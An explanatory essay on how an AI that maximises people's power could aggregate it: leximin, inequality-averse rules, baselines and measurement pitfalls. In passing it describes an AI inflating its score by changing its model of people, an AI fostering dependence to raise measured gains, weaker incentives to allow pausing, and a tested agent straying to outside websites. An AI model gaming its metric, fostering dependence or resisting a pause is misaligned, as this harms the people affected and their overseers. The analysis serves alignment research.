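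A more direct argument for leximin is that nobody should be left powerless so that others can have more of what they already have. Like other arguments that rely on the special importance of a person's first bit, it does not extend to people who have plenty, so it cannot justify the absolute priority that leximin also gives a person with 1,000 bits over people with 1,001.

### Hammond's equity axiom

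The economist Peter Hammond derived leximin from judgements about choices that affect only two people. Suppose a choice affects only Ana and Carla, and Ana will have less than Carla whatever the AI does. Hammond's equity axiom requires the AI to choose what is better for Ana. Bosmans and Ooghe explain that the axiom approves any transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one, however much is lost in the process, whereas Pigou–Dalton covers only transfers in which nothing is lost. They credit Hammond with proving, in 1976, that leximin is the only criterion that satisfies the axiom, treats people anonymously and counts any gain to one person as an improvement if no one else loses.

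Giving a person priority over each better-off person separately leads to giving them priority over all of those people together. Suppose Ana has 1 bit and a thousand others have 10 each. An AI takes 7 bits from one of the others and gives Ana a thousandth of a bit. Under Hammond's axiom this is an improvement, because Ana still has less than the person who lost. The AI then does the same with each of the remaining 999. Every step counts as an improvement, so the whole series does too, even though it leaves Ana with 2 bits and the others with 3. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proved more generally that a rule which is equitable in conflicts between two people is equitable, in the same sense, in every choice.

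d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, call the lowest rank that a choice affects a "dictator". They grant that the axiom may appeal to some people, but think that its extremism becomes clear when the worst-off person is in conflict with everyone else. It is already fairly clear with two people. Anyone who would refuse to take 7 bits from Carla so that Ana can have a thousandth of one has rejected the axiom.

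### Leximin as a limit

The power family approaches leximin as ε increases, and *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) accordingly treats max-min fairness as a limiting case of the family. When ε is above 1, the best plan is the one with the smallest value of

1/I₁^(ε−1) + 1/I₂^(ε−1) + … + 1/Iₙ^(ε−1)

As ε increases, the person with the fewest bits contributes a larger share of this sum. If that person has the same amount under two plans, their terms cancel and the comparison increasingly depends on the next-lowest amount, so the limit is leximin rather than maximin. In Gibson's example, the rule favours the plan that gives people 55, 5 and 2 bits when ε is below about 4.8, and the plan that gives them 6, 6 and 2 when ε is higher.

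In the exchange example, Ana's second bit counts as much as 1.7 billion eleventh bits at ε = 10. At ε = 11 it counts as much as 16 billion, more than the number of people alive. Enough eleventh bits can still outweigh a smaller gain for Ana, however. At ε = 11, a thousandth of a bit for her counts only as much as about 160 million eleventh bits, whereas under leximin no number of them would outweigh it.

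Leximin is awkward for an AI that has to estimate people's power, because a tiny error can reverse its ranking of two plans. Suppose one plan gives Ana 1 bit and everyone else 10, while another gives Ana 1.0001 bits and everyone else 2. Leximin ranks the second plan higher, but an error of slightly more than a ten-thousandth of a bit in estimating Ana's power could reverse the ranking. Heitzig and Potham exclude such jumps by requiring continuity.

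Leximin also conflicts with their AI's random choice between plans, which depends on how much better one plan scores than another. As *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) points out, no single numerical welfare function can represent leximin, so it ranks plans without measuring how much better one is than another.

Giving priority to the worst off reduces the total benefit by an amount that depends on the setting. In *Fair Influence Maximization*, Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues (2020) studied how to choose people to spread a public-health or safety message through a social network. Maximin can sharply reduce the number of people reached, because communities with few connections are hard to reach. In a case study on landslide risk in Sitka, Alaska, they varied the inequality aversion of a power rule. Reducing the gap between the best- and worst-reached communities to 4% lowered total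 reach by 36%, while allowing a gap of 26% lowered it by only 5%.

Prioritising the worst off can sacrifice less in kidney exchange than in the budget example. Patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors in cycles. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) finds that fairness need not reduce the number of transplants if only two pairs can swap at a time. If up to three pairs can swap, including any particular patient who could take part in a cycle reduces the number of transplants by at most three. The budget example has no comparable limit, because leximin gives everyone the same number of bits, and the person who needs more of the budget for each bit takes ten-elevenths of it, however large it is.

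### Between finite weights and absolute priority

Many people would like a rule that lets large gains to others outweigh a tiny loss to Ana, but never lets trivial gains add up to outweigh a large one. Rules with finite weights do let trivial gains add up in this way. At ε = 2, raising Ana from 1 bit to 2 counts as much as giving a thousandth of a bit to each of about 50,000 people who have 10 bits. Under the exponential rule at ξ = 1, the number is about 370,000 people. A thousandth of a bit adds less than one option to the 1,024 that each of them already has.

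In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne considered four conditions and examined whether any ranking can do both.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Non-aggregative priority | For any gain to a worst-off person, some loss to the best-off people is so small that the gain outweighs it, however many of them suffer it |
| Minimal aggregation | A small enough loss to one person and large enough gains to everyone else make things better |
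| Replication invariance | Copying everyone the same number of times in both situations leaves the ranking unchanged |
| Acyclicity | If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then C is not better than A, and likewise for longer chains |

No ranking satisfies all four conditions. This remains true if the priority condition applies only when the worst-off person is very badly off and the best-off people are very well off, and the aggregation condition applies only to large populations. If the ranking must also satisfy Pigou–Dalton, the impossibility holds even when the priority condition is further limited to gains above a certain size.

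In their example, with the amounts read as bits, 100 people start with 0 and 400 start with 200 each. Suppose priority implies that taking 1 bit from each of the 400 to give 3 bits to one of the 100 is an improvement. Doing this once for each of the 100 leaves them with 3 bits each and the 400 with 100 each. By acyclicity, the starting point cannot be better than this result.

Now take a group of five, where one person has 3 bits and the other four have 100 each. Suppose the aggregation ranks this group as better off if that person has 0 bits and the others have 200 each. A hundred copies of this group make up the population of 500, so by replication invariance the starting point is better after all.

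With these numbers, a defender of priority can deny that the exchange in the group of five is an improvement, since 100 bits is already an enormous number of options, but the proof works with any numbers. Leximin forbids the exchange even if the person with least loses only a thousandth of a bit and the others gain as much as one likes.

Defenders of finite weights reject the priority condition instead. Nojoumian (2024), in *Partial Aggregation for Prioritarians*, agrees with Adler's argument that absolute priority is the more counterintuitive of the two extremes. Some philosophers also distrust intuitions about very large numbers of people. Defenders can also reply that, in the example, losses that look trivial one at a time have halved what each of the 400 had.

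The philosopher Thomas Scanlon offers a case on the other side. An accident traps Jones in a television transmitter room, where he suffers extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon holds that we should not make Jones wait, however many people are watching. The case is persuasive, but it supports only the priority condition. Leximin would interrupt the match even to spare Jones a slight itch, if he were also the worst-off person.

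Nojoumian recommends finite weights and an upper limit on how much any one person's gains can count. Within the power family, this rules out an ε of 1 or less, as Fleurbaey and Zambrano's test did. Trivial gains to many people can still outweigh Ana's.

Some rules avoid the impossibility by giving up replication invariance. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe one that gives the best-off person a weight of 1, the next 2, the next 4, and so on down to the worst off. In a household of two, it ranks 3 and 10 above 5 and 5, by 16 to 15. Combining two such households reverses the ranking, and 5 each beats 3, 3, 10 and 10 by 75 to 66. An AI following this rule would therefore treat each household differently depending on how many others like it there were. Fleurbaey and colleagues find replication invariance compelling, but grant that inequality may seem more alarming when more people suffer from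 it.

*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2025) shows that such rank weights become extreme in a large population, even when each weight is only 1% larger than the next. With these weights and a square-root function, raising one person from 90 to 100 outweighs raising 999,000 others from 100 to 300. Sakamoto proposes a rule that combines the average with the total shortfall below a threshold, in proportions that depend on population size. This rule can let large gains to a given share of the population outweigh one person's small loss. No rule that meets the priority condition and counts a gain to everyone as an improvement can let large gains to a fixed number of people, such as 10,000, outweigh such a loss.

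Another option is to limit aggregation to people below a poverty line. The AI would first reduce the total shortfall below the line and use finite weights only to break ties. With a line at 1 bit, no gain to people above it could justify taking someone's last choice, which is close to what Heitzig and Potham want. But the AI would also reduce everyone else from 10 bits to 1 in order to raise one person from 0.5 bits to 0.51.

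Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon suggested comparing individual complaints, meaning how much worse each person fares under one plan than under the other, and choosing the plan whose largest complaint is smaller. An AI that does this can end up ranking plans in a cycle. Suppose complaints depend on the square root of what people have. A plan that gives three people 1, 0 and 17 is then better than one that gives them 0, 0 and 25, and 1, 1 and 15 is better still, but 0, 0 and 25 is better than 1, 1 and 15. Measuring complaints against the best that each person could get under any available plan removes the cycle. The choice between two plans can then depend on whether a third is available, and Fleurbaey and his co-authors disagree among themselves about whether that is acceptable.

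Sakamoto also proved that leximin is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, replication invariance, the requirement to count every free gain, and a stronger version of the priority condition. The stronger version requires that, for every size of gain to a worse-off person, some size of loss never outweighs it, no matter how many better-off people suffer the loss or how much everyone has. Someone who doesn't want small losses to add up therefore needs to either specify a level above which they can or accept absolute priority.

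### Computing a leximin plan

Leximin is usually harder to optimize than a sum. Suppose indivisible goods are being divided, and each person's value for a set of items is the sum of their values for the individual items. Giving each item to whoever values it most then maximizes the total value. Maximizing the value received by the worst-off person is NP-hard even in this case, so probably no method is fast for every instance.

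*Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by allowing lotteries. The method needs a procedure that can maximise any weighted sum of people's amounts, and it runs in rounds, one for each person. The first round looks for the lottery that makes the lowest expected amount as large as possible. The second keeps that amount and makes the sum of the two lowest expected amounts as large as possible, and so on. Within each round, the method tests possible targets by running the weighted-sum procedure repeatedly with different weights.

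If the procedure is exact, the result is exactly leximin in expected amounts, and the running time grows only moderately with the number of people. If the procedure always reaches at least 90% of the largest sum, the result is a 90% approximation to leximin. This guarantee is weak because the definition places no requirement on other people's amounts once the lowest expected amount is above 90% of its best possible value. Hartman and colleagues leave open whether a similar method can meet a stronger definition from 2023. *Fairly Wired* (2025) uses the same kind of approximation to divide electricity.

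The guarantee also covers only what people can expect before the draw. The method can produce a lottery that leaves the loser with no choice at all, as can the exponential rule when an AI applies it before a coin toss. The method does ensure that no possible result of the draw could be improved for one person without making it worse for another. It remains open whether a lottery can also be fair after the draw, and whether the method can help to find a single leximin outcome without a lottery.

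The proof also requires that nobody's amount is negative. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power can be negative if goals concern only final outcomes, so the guarantee may not hold for an AI that uses that version of the measure.

A lottery is easier to accept when the AI can repeat it often. If the AI draws lots every morning for a shared machine, each person's access over a year will be close to their expected share. If a single draw decides who can leave a locked institution, the loser has no later draws to make up for the loss.

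## Where zero lies and what one unit is worth

Leximin uses only the order of people's amounts of power, so it ranks outcomes the same way whether an AI measures power in bits or in effective options. The other rules can rank outcomes differently when the unit changes, and some of them break down when somebody's power is zero.

### Bits or options

A designer who wants to favour people with little power might add up the square roots of everyone's number of options. Although the square root is concave, in the exchange example this rule values an eleventh bit about 23 times as highly as Ana's second. The eleventh bit takes someone from 1,024 options to 2,048, which raises the square root from 32 to 45.3, while Ana's second bit takes her from 2 options to 4, which raises it from 1.4 to 2.

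The rules are easier to compare when they are all expressed in options instead of bits. The table gives each rule's inequality aversion with respect to options, which is the ε of the power family. X is a person's number of options and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Rule | Inequality aversion in options | At 2 options | At 1,024 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of options | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
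| Product of bits | 1 + 1/ln X | 2.44 | 1.14 |
| Exponential rule | 1 + ξ | 2 at ξ = 1 | 2 at ξ = 1 |

The product of bits (or the sum of their logarithms) is therefore close to the plain sum for people with many options but very different for people with hardly any. Its inequality aversion is 11.5 at 1.1 options and grows without limit as a person's options approach one. If one person has 20 bits and another has 21, the product gives the first person's next bit only about 5% more weight, whereas the exponential rule at ξ = 1 gives it twice the weight. Below about 2.7 options, the product is more inequality-averse than that exponential rule.

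The unit also affects which rules satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle. Suppose Carla goes from 64 options to 60 and Ben goes from 4 to 8. Measured in options, this is an equal transfer, so under the principle it is an improvement. Measured in bits, the transfer is unequal, because Ben gains 1 bit and Carla loses only 0.09.

This change raises the plain sum of bits from 8 to 8.9. Every equal transfer of options from someone with more to someone with less raises the sum if it doesn't reverse their order, because the person with fewer options always gains more bits than the other loses. So the plain sum satisfies Pigou–Dalton for options but violates it for bits. Anyone who objects that the plain sum ignores inequality has to explain why inequality in bits matters rather than inequality in options.

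Heitzig and Potham state the principle in bits, which is stricter than stating it in options. Any rule that satisfies it in bits and counts every gain as an improvement also satisfies it in options, but not the other way round. The principle would have admitted both the plain sum and the sum of square roots if it had been stated in options, although some of their other conditions would still have excluded both.

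A good argument for measuring one person's power in bits is that bits add up across independent choices, like lengths laid end to end, while the numbers of options multiply. Nebel, in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, describes this kind of addition as the standard way to construct a ratio scale, which has a fixed zero and a free choice of unit. But adding up bits within Ben's own life doesn't show that a bit gained by Ben makes up for a bit lost by Carla.

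### Changes of measurement that make no difference

Some features of a scale are conventions, and a ranking of outcomes shouldn't depend on them. d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, sort aggregation rules by the changes of measurement that leave their rankings alone. Applied to power, their classification looks like this:

| Rule | Change that leaves its ranking unchanged | What the change does to options |
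|---|---|---|
| Sum of bits | A separate zero for each person | Multiplies each person's options by a number of their own |
| Product of bits | A separate unit for each person | Raises each person's options to a power of their own |
| Power family | A common change of unit | Raises everyone's options to the same power |
| Exponential rule | A common shift of the zero | Multiplies everyone's options by the same number |
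| Leximin | Any common increasing transformation | Any common increasing transformation |

Giving Ben a separate zero might mean adding 5 bits to his power under every plan and nothing to anyone else's. Every plan's total rises by 5, so the plain sum ranks the plans as before. Measuring Ben's power in half-bits doubles every product, so the ranking by product stays the same, but the ranking by sum can change. The plain sum therefore requires a common unit but not a common zero, and the reverse is true of the product.

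The converse also holds. d'Aspremont and Gevers consider rankings that treat people anonymously, count every gain as an improvement and have no sudden jumps. Such a ranking must use the sum if it doesn't depend on where each person's zero lies, and the product if all amounts are positive and it doesn't depend on each person's unit. They prove the second result from the first by taking exponentials and logarithms, the same step that turns a sum of bits into a product of options.

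Rules with a common unit or a common zero allow more formulas. d'Aspremont and Gevers credit the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson with showing that separability narrows the choice to specific ones. If only the common unit is a matter of convention, the formula belongs to the power family, which includes the product. If only the common zero is a matter of convention, the formula is exponential or the plain sum. Heitzig and Potham get the exponential rule from the second case, because their delay invariance is equivalent to shifting everyone's bits equally. They cite a 1980 paper by the economist Kevin Roberts for the list of possible formulas.

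Bits seem to fit the common-unit case better. Zero bits has a definite meaning, but the bit is a conventional unit. One could instead measure power in decimal digits, where one digit is a choice among ten options, or 3.32 bits. The power family gives the same ranking in either unit. The exponential rule does too, but only if the designer also changes ξ from 1 to 3.32. That change is easy, so needing it isn't a serious fault, but it means that choosing ξ = 1 is a judgement about how much doubling someone's options matters. Nebel (2024) regards a ratio scale shared by everyone as the strongest scale on which one could plausibly measure welfare. If the same limit holds for power, the measurements don't determine ξ, and the designer has to choose it.

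Leximin needs the least information. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that if there are three or more people and an AI can tell who has more power but not how much more, leximin is the only separable rule that counts every gain and meets two weak fairness conditions. This supports leximin when measurements are crude but still rank people's power correctly.

### Zero bits and fewer than zero

Empowerment can't fall below 0 bits, the level of a person whose actions make no difference to the outcome. That zero means the same thing for everybody, as a product of individual empowerments requires.

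Heitzig and Potham's measure can fall below zero when the possible goals are final outcomes, exactly one of which will come about. At ζ = 2, it falls to −log₂ k bits if chance alone decides among k equally likely outcomes. That is −2 bits if one of four doors opens at random, and −10 bits for 1,024 outcomes. The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so the sum of logarithms gives no answer. Multiplying the amounts directly is worse, because the product can fall when both people gain. If Ben and Carla have −2 bits each, their product is 4, the same as if they had 2 bits each, and improving both to −1 lowers it to 1.

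The exponential rule accepts negative numbers but can give them surprising weights. Someone who faces one fixed result and someone who faces a lottery over 1,024 results both have no influence over what happens. Yet at ξ = 1, the next bit for the person in the lottery counts 1,024 times as much, and replacing the lottery with a fixed result counts as a gain of 10 bits, although the person still has no say. Some credit for predictability is reasonable, since people can plan around a known result, but 10 bits seems far too much. The figure also depends on how finely the designer divides the possible results. If the designer groups the same 1,024 results into four equally likely kinds, the person has −2 bits instead of −10.

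The main version in the 2026 paper rules out negative power by assuming that everyone has always attained at least one goal. This can give people who control nothing a score above zero. In an alternative version in Heitzig and Potham's appendix, every possible situation counts as a goal. Under that version, a prisoner who is certain to pass through eight situations in a fixed order, counting the present one, and can change none of them has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power, ignoring the discount for delay. The prisoner's empowerment is 0, while a person with a free choice among eight doors has 3 bits of empowerment. An AI that used this version could overlook people whose lives are full of events they don't control.

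*Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Weymark and Tsui, 1997) considers continuous rankings that do not depend on the unit used for each person and that count a gain for everybody as an improvement. If nobody's amount is negative, the ranking must follow a product of the amounts, possibly with a different exponent for each person. If amounts can be negative, one person's amount must determine the whole ranking. A ranking that must also count a gain for one person alone as an improvement exists only where everyone's amount is above zero. The product is therefore suitable only for positive amounts, and no formula with the same properties can extend it beyond them.

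One solution is to allow discontinuous rankings. *Nash social welfare orderings* describes rankings that cover zero and negative amounts and still don't depend on the unit used for each person. Some of them are continuous as long as nobody's amount changes sign. d'Aspremont and Gevers give an example of why a change of sign is awkward. A manager can sensibly compare two salespeople by the ratio of their sales, but the ratio of one department's profit to another's loss means little.

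### A person who stays at zero

The product can fail to rank plans even when no one's empowerment is negative. Suppose Ana has 0 bits and nothing the AI can do will change that. Every plan then has a product of zero, so the AI is indifferent between giving nine other people 10 bits each and leaving them with 0. Rules in the power family with ε above 1 have the same problem, because Ana's term, and therefore the total, is minus infinity under every plan.

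Cousins and colleagues use the standard repair, which first maximises the number of people above zero and then maximises the product for those people alone. The AI can now help the nine, but it leaves Ana out of the calculation. That is harmless if she is beyond help, but the repair can also leave out people whom the AI could help. Suppose the AI has two hours. It could use both to give Ana 10 bits, or use one hour on each of two other people to give them a hundredth of a bit each. Under the repair, it helps the other two, because that puts two people above zero instead of one.

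In other cases the repaired rule requires large sacrifices for almost no gain. Suppose one plan leaves Ana at 0 and gives the nine others 10 bits each, while another gives all ten people a thousandth of a bit. The repaired rule ranks the second plan higher because it puts ten people above zero instead of nine. A tiny error in estimating Ana's power could therefore determine whether an AI following the rule ignores her or gives up nearly all of the others' power for her sake.

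Adding a constant to everyone's bits, as Barman and colleagues do, avoids this but weakens the priority given to people with less power. If power can fall to −10 bits, the constant has to be at least 10. With exactly 10 added, Ana's second bit in the exchange example counts 1.8 times as much as an eleventh bit, down from 7.3 times without the constant. The exponential rule needs no such constant. A person stuck at 0 bits adds 1 to the sum of disempowerment under every plan, so the AI ranks the plans by what they do for everyone else.

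### Choosing a baseline

A designer can set the zero point for each person's power at a baseline other than having no choice, such as what the person has now, what they would have without the AI, or a guaranteed minimum. Suppose Ana has 2 bits and needs 2 units of resources for each further bit, while Carla has 6 bits and needs 1 unit. Without the AI services that both already use, Ana would still have 2 bits but Carla would have only 3. The AI has 12 more units to divide between them and maximises the product of the amounts by which they exceed their baselines.

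| Baseline | Units spent on Ana | Ana's bits | Carla's bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present power (Ana 2, Carla 6) | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| No choice (0 for both) | 7 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Power without the AI (Ana 2, Carla 3) | 7.5 | 5.75 | 10.5 |
| Guaranteed minimum (4 for both) | 9 | 6.5 | 9 |

Maximizing the plain sum would give all 12 units to Carla whatever the baseline. The exponential rule at ξ = 1 would bring Ana to 7 bits and Carla to 8 with either of the two common baselines. If the rule were applied to gains over present power instead, Ana would end up with only 5.7 bits.

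Present power is the easiest baseline to defend when an AI has one narrow task, such as sharing out time on a machine. The defense assumes that one can measure what a person gets from the task separately from the rest of their life, an assumption the economist Moulin calls "microwelfarist". This makes Ana's lack of power elsewhere irrelevant. Using present power as the baseline also protects people who hold power over others. If Carla can lock Ben's door, a plan that takes this ability away puts her below her baseline, so a rule that multiplies gains rules it out however much Ben would gain.

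Measuring gains from what people would have without the AI creates a different danger, because an AI that maximised those gains would have a reason to make people dependent on it. Carla has 6 bits with the AI and would have 3 without it, so her gain is 3. If she forgets how to do her work unaided, so that she would have only 1 bit without the AI, her measured gain rises to 5, although she can do no more than before. Estimating the baseline once, before the AI starts work, removes that incentive, but the estimate becomes outdated as the world changes.

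Heitzig and Potham take power without the AI into account in another way, by suggesting that the AI's model of the world include some chance that the AI stops working. What people could do without it then becomes part of their expected power, so dependence lowers the score instead of raising it. This matters because, in their analysis of a pause button, the AI has less incentive to let people pause it the more power they would lose during the pause.

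A designer can also measure power from a worst case. The zero in *The ordinal Nash social welfare function* is a single state of society that is worst for everyone, like Nakamura and Kaneko's origin. d'Aspremont and Gevers also allow each person to have a different worst outcome. With empowerment, the shared and individual worst cases often coincide, because each person's empowerment is lowest when they have no choice.

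Of the baselines in the table, a guaranteed minimum directs the most help to Ana, but the product works only if the AI can lift everybody above it. Ana needs 4 units to reach the minimum of 4 bits. With a budget under 4 units, she stays below the baseline and the negative numbers return. The "sufficientist" ranking in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy handles shortfalls better. It gives absolute priority to people below the threshold and adds up everything people have above it. With 12 units and a threshold of 4 bits, the AI would spend 4 units on Ana and the other 8 on Carla, leaving Ana with 4 bits and Carla with 14. Ana gets less this way than under any baseline in the table.

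Baselines can also limit an AI that pursues some other aim. Heitzig and Potham propose one version in which an action is permissible only if its expected consequences are at least as good as a future where aggregate power stays at its present level. If an accident cuts everyone's power from 10 bits to 6, the AI then has to preserve only 6. A limit based on the starting level would keep the standard at 10, but they warn that it may be impossible to meet. Both versions protect only the aggregate, so Ana can still lose power if others gain enough.

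## Whether one person's bit can be compared with another's

The exchange and budget examples both assume that one bit for Ana is as much power as one bit for somebody else. Such comparisons are more plausible for bits than for pleasure, which nobody can observe directly. The number of rooms a person can reach depends on the building and the person's body, and anyone with a floor plan can check it. But the number of bits also depends on choices the measure's designer has to make, and these can change who appears to have less.

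### The case for comparing bits

Salge and colleagues call empowerment universal because the same formula applies to anything that acts on a world and perceives the result. They write that one can still compute a comparable value even if an agent's body changes completely. They suggest using the measure to compare different organisms, or one kind of organism before and after it evolves a new sensor. If those comparisons work, it should be easy to compare two people.

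Another reason, according to Heitzig and Potham, is that their measure of capability, which runs from 0 to 1 for each goal, avoids domination by "utility monsters". The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined such a monster as a being that always gains far more utility from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. An AI that maximised total utility would have to give it everything. Since capability can't exceed 1, nobody can gain a million times as much as others from attaining a goal.

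But that limit applies to each goal separately, and a person's bits keep growing as the number of goals they can choose from grows. As in the budget example, maximizing the plain sum would still direct everything to whoever gains the most bits per unit of resources, much as it would to a utility monster. The exponential rule prevents this because all the bits a person could still gain have a finite total value. The protection therefore comes mostly from the aggregation rule and only partly from the range of the capabilities.

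### How the measurement can reverse the order

Suppose Dora uses a wheelchair and Emil walks. They are at the entrance of a two-floor building with 16 rooms on each floor and stairs but no lift. Dora is faster on level ground. Within a minute she can reach any of the 16 rooms downstairs, while Emil can reach any of six rooms downstairs or two upstairs. Within ten minutes Emil can reach any of the 32 rooms.

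| What the AI counts | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms within one minute | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Rooms within ten minutes | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| Floors within one minute | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Every figure in the table is correct. If the AI counts rooms within one minute, the exponential rule at ξ = 1 gives Emil's next bit twice the weight of Dora's, and the AI might lend him a scooter. With either of the other two measurements, the rule gives Dora's next bit twice the weight of Emil's, and the AI might have a lift installed.

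A short time horizon can hide large differences. Salge and colleagues point out that when an AI looks only one step ahead, someone locked in a room with walls one step away can score the same as someone in an open field. A very long horizon can also hide differences. In their maze of 100 squares, an agent looking 100 steps ahead can reach every square from anywhere, so every position scores log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. A long horizon would likewise hide the difference between someone who can cross town in ten minutes and someone who needs all day.

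*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) finds that a characteristic horizon can emerge from the way a system moves. Using that horizon may work for one machine, but Dora and Emil move differently, so each could get a different horizon. Heitzig and Potham's discount for delay replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one, but a designer still has to choose the discount rate.

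The grid used to divide positions into outcomes can make empowerment differ between otherwise equivalent positions. Suppose an agent on a line can move 0.2 units in either direction, and the AI rounds the agent's position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 the agent can end up at 1 or 2, so it has 1 bit. From 1.0 it always ends up at 1, so it has 0 bits, although the two places are otherwise alike. Salge and colleagues describe this problem and, for a related one, advise using the same divisions throughout.

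Even when the AI uses the same grid for everybody, who has more empowerment can depend on the grid's spacing. Suppose one person can move along a 64-metre corridor and another can move around a room of 4 by 4 metres. If the AI distinguishes positions a metre apart, the first has 64 positions, or 6 bits, and the second has 16, or 4 bits. If it distinguishes positions 12.5 centimetres apart, the first has 512 positions, or 9 bits, and the second has 1,024, or 10 bits. The order reverses because each halving of the distance adds one bit in the corridor and two in the room.

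Noise has a similar effect when positions vary continuously. A noiseless position could carry unlimited information, so designers have to assume some noise to get a finite number of bits. *C-STEP* (2026) shows that, for an agent whose actions have deterministic results, this assumption lowers the score of every situation by the same constant, so the agent's best situations stay the same. But the constant can differ between people, because less noise adds more bits for someone who can move in more independent directions.

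The strength of a person's actions can also change which of two situations gives them more empowerment. Salge and colleagues summarise experiments with a simulated pendulum in which one position had more empowerment than another when the motor was weak, but less when it was strong.

Under the original definition of empowerment, a person's score also depends on what they can perceive. A blind person who flips a silent light switch may perceive no difference and so have 0 bits of influence over the light, while a sighted person has 1 bit. Salge and colleagues describe a simulated agent that could push a box but not perceive it, so its score was the same as if the box weren't there. When they let it perceive the box, its score near the box rose, although its actions had no new effects. If the AI instead counts changes in the world, whether or not the person perceives them, the blind person also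 gets 1 bit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" in the formula to select what the agent seeks to control, and someone has to decide what that sensor includes.

The AI also needs a model of how everyone else behaves. In the staircase lamp example, Ben has 0 bits if the AI assumes the person at the other switch flips it at random, and 1 bit if the AI assumes that person leaves it alone. Heitzig and Potham average over all the goals other people might have. This is reasonable, but it overestimates the power of someone whose neighbours are hostile.

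### Estimating power from records

In realistic settings an AI has to estimate power from data, and it will have much more data on some people than on others. With very few observations, every action may seem to have its own distinct result, which inflates the estimate. But if the AI treats the results as uncertain because it has little data on them, the estimate falls. Salge and colleagues describe both errors, so it is hard to say in advance whether an AI would overestimate or underestimate the power of people it rarely observes.

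*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a method for estimating the effective empowerment of AI agents from written records. Counting outcomes fails with such records because they can describe the same situation in many different words. The method therefore converts descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. It then measures how much knowing the agent's action improves predictions of what the agent will observe later.

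They tested the method in a grid world and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods. When they reworded the descriptions, the typical error from counting was 0.30 bits in the grid world and 0.44 in the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for the new method. An error of 0.30 bits is large, since agents in a similar grid world had about 0.19 bits on average.

The estimates usually rose with success at the agents' tasks, but there were exceptions. In airline customer service tests, larger models did better and had higher estimated empowerment. In a retail version, where all three models failed more than 90% of the time, the smallest model had the highest estimate. The smaller models made many different invalid requests and got many different error messages, which looked like influence. Another model scored well on web tasks partly because it left the test site for outside websites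 in 40% of its attempts.

These were AI agents, but the method builds on the one Myers and colleagues used to measure how much influence people have. An AI that used this method might conclude that a person who keeps making new mistakes on an online form has more power than someone who fills it in correctly.

### Goals that come in many versions

Counting attainable goals instead of outcomes avoids some of these problems but makes the result depend on the list of goals. Suppose Ben can see a doctor, get to work, vote or visit a friend, and Carla can only listen to music. If each of these is one goal on the list, Ben has 2 bits and Carla has 0. If the list divides music into 16 genres and Carla can choose any of them, she has 4 bits and appears better off than Ben.

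Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix that some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader, which can distort the measure and invites manipulation. Their alternative version counts every situation as a goal, so it needs no list of goals, but its result depends on how finely the AI's model divides situations. A model that distinguishes 16 genres of music but only one kind of medical appointment would distort the measure in the same way a list of goals can.

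### People whom the AI expects to make mistakes

Heitzig and Potham's measure also depends on how well the AI thinks people use their options. Suppose two people each face four doors. One gets through the intended door 90% of the time and the other half the time. Both have 2 bits of empowerment, because empowerment measures what people could do if they used their options perfectly. At ζ = 2, Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the first person 1.7 bits of individual power and the second 0. At ξ = 1, the second person's next bit counts more than three times as much as the first's.

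There is good reason to take mistakes into account. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* imagines an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. If 1,024 buttons each reliably did something different, the person would have 10 bits of empowerment whether or not anyone explained the buttons. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, a person who had to press buttons at random would have almost no power, and an explanation would give them 10 bits.

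This could benefit people with cognitive disabilities. An AI that measured only empowerment would see no problem with a form that most people can fill in but they can't. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, they have less power and therefore get priority. Heitzig and Potham also let a person's assumed rationality vary with the situation, which gives the AI a reason to create situations where people can decide more easily, for example by offering clearer instructions or more time.

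But the AI may also help by removing options, since in Heitzig and Potham's model of error, careless people do best with few options. If it mistakes the careful person who would do best with 19 options for a careless one and offers only 2, that person has about 0.9 bits instead of 2.4. The AI would have no sign of its mistake, since its model implies that more options would have made things worse.

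Such mistakes seem most likely with people who behave in unfamiliar ways. If someone wants something that isn't among the goals in the AI's model, purposeful behaviour can look like a series of errors. A person with a disability may take an unusual route to an ordinary goal, which can also look like an error. An AI that infers competence from behaviour should therefore let people correct its estimate and be cautious about shortening anyone's list of options.

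The behaviour model also gives an AI a way to improve its score without helping anyone. Take the person who gets through the right door half the time. If the AI raises its estimate of their success rate to 90%, their measured power rises by 1.7 bits while their life stays the same. Heitzig and Potham warn that convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour, could lead to "wishful thinking".

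Lowering an estimate can be just as harmful to other people. At ξ = 1, if an AI underestimates a capable person's power by 3 bits, that person's next bit counts eight times as much as it should. A company could model its paying customers as careless and so favour them while claiming to treat everyone alike. Anonymity doesn't prevent this, because it applies only after the AI has estimated everyone's power.

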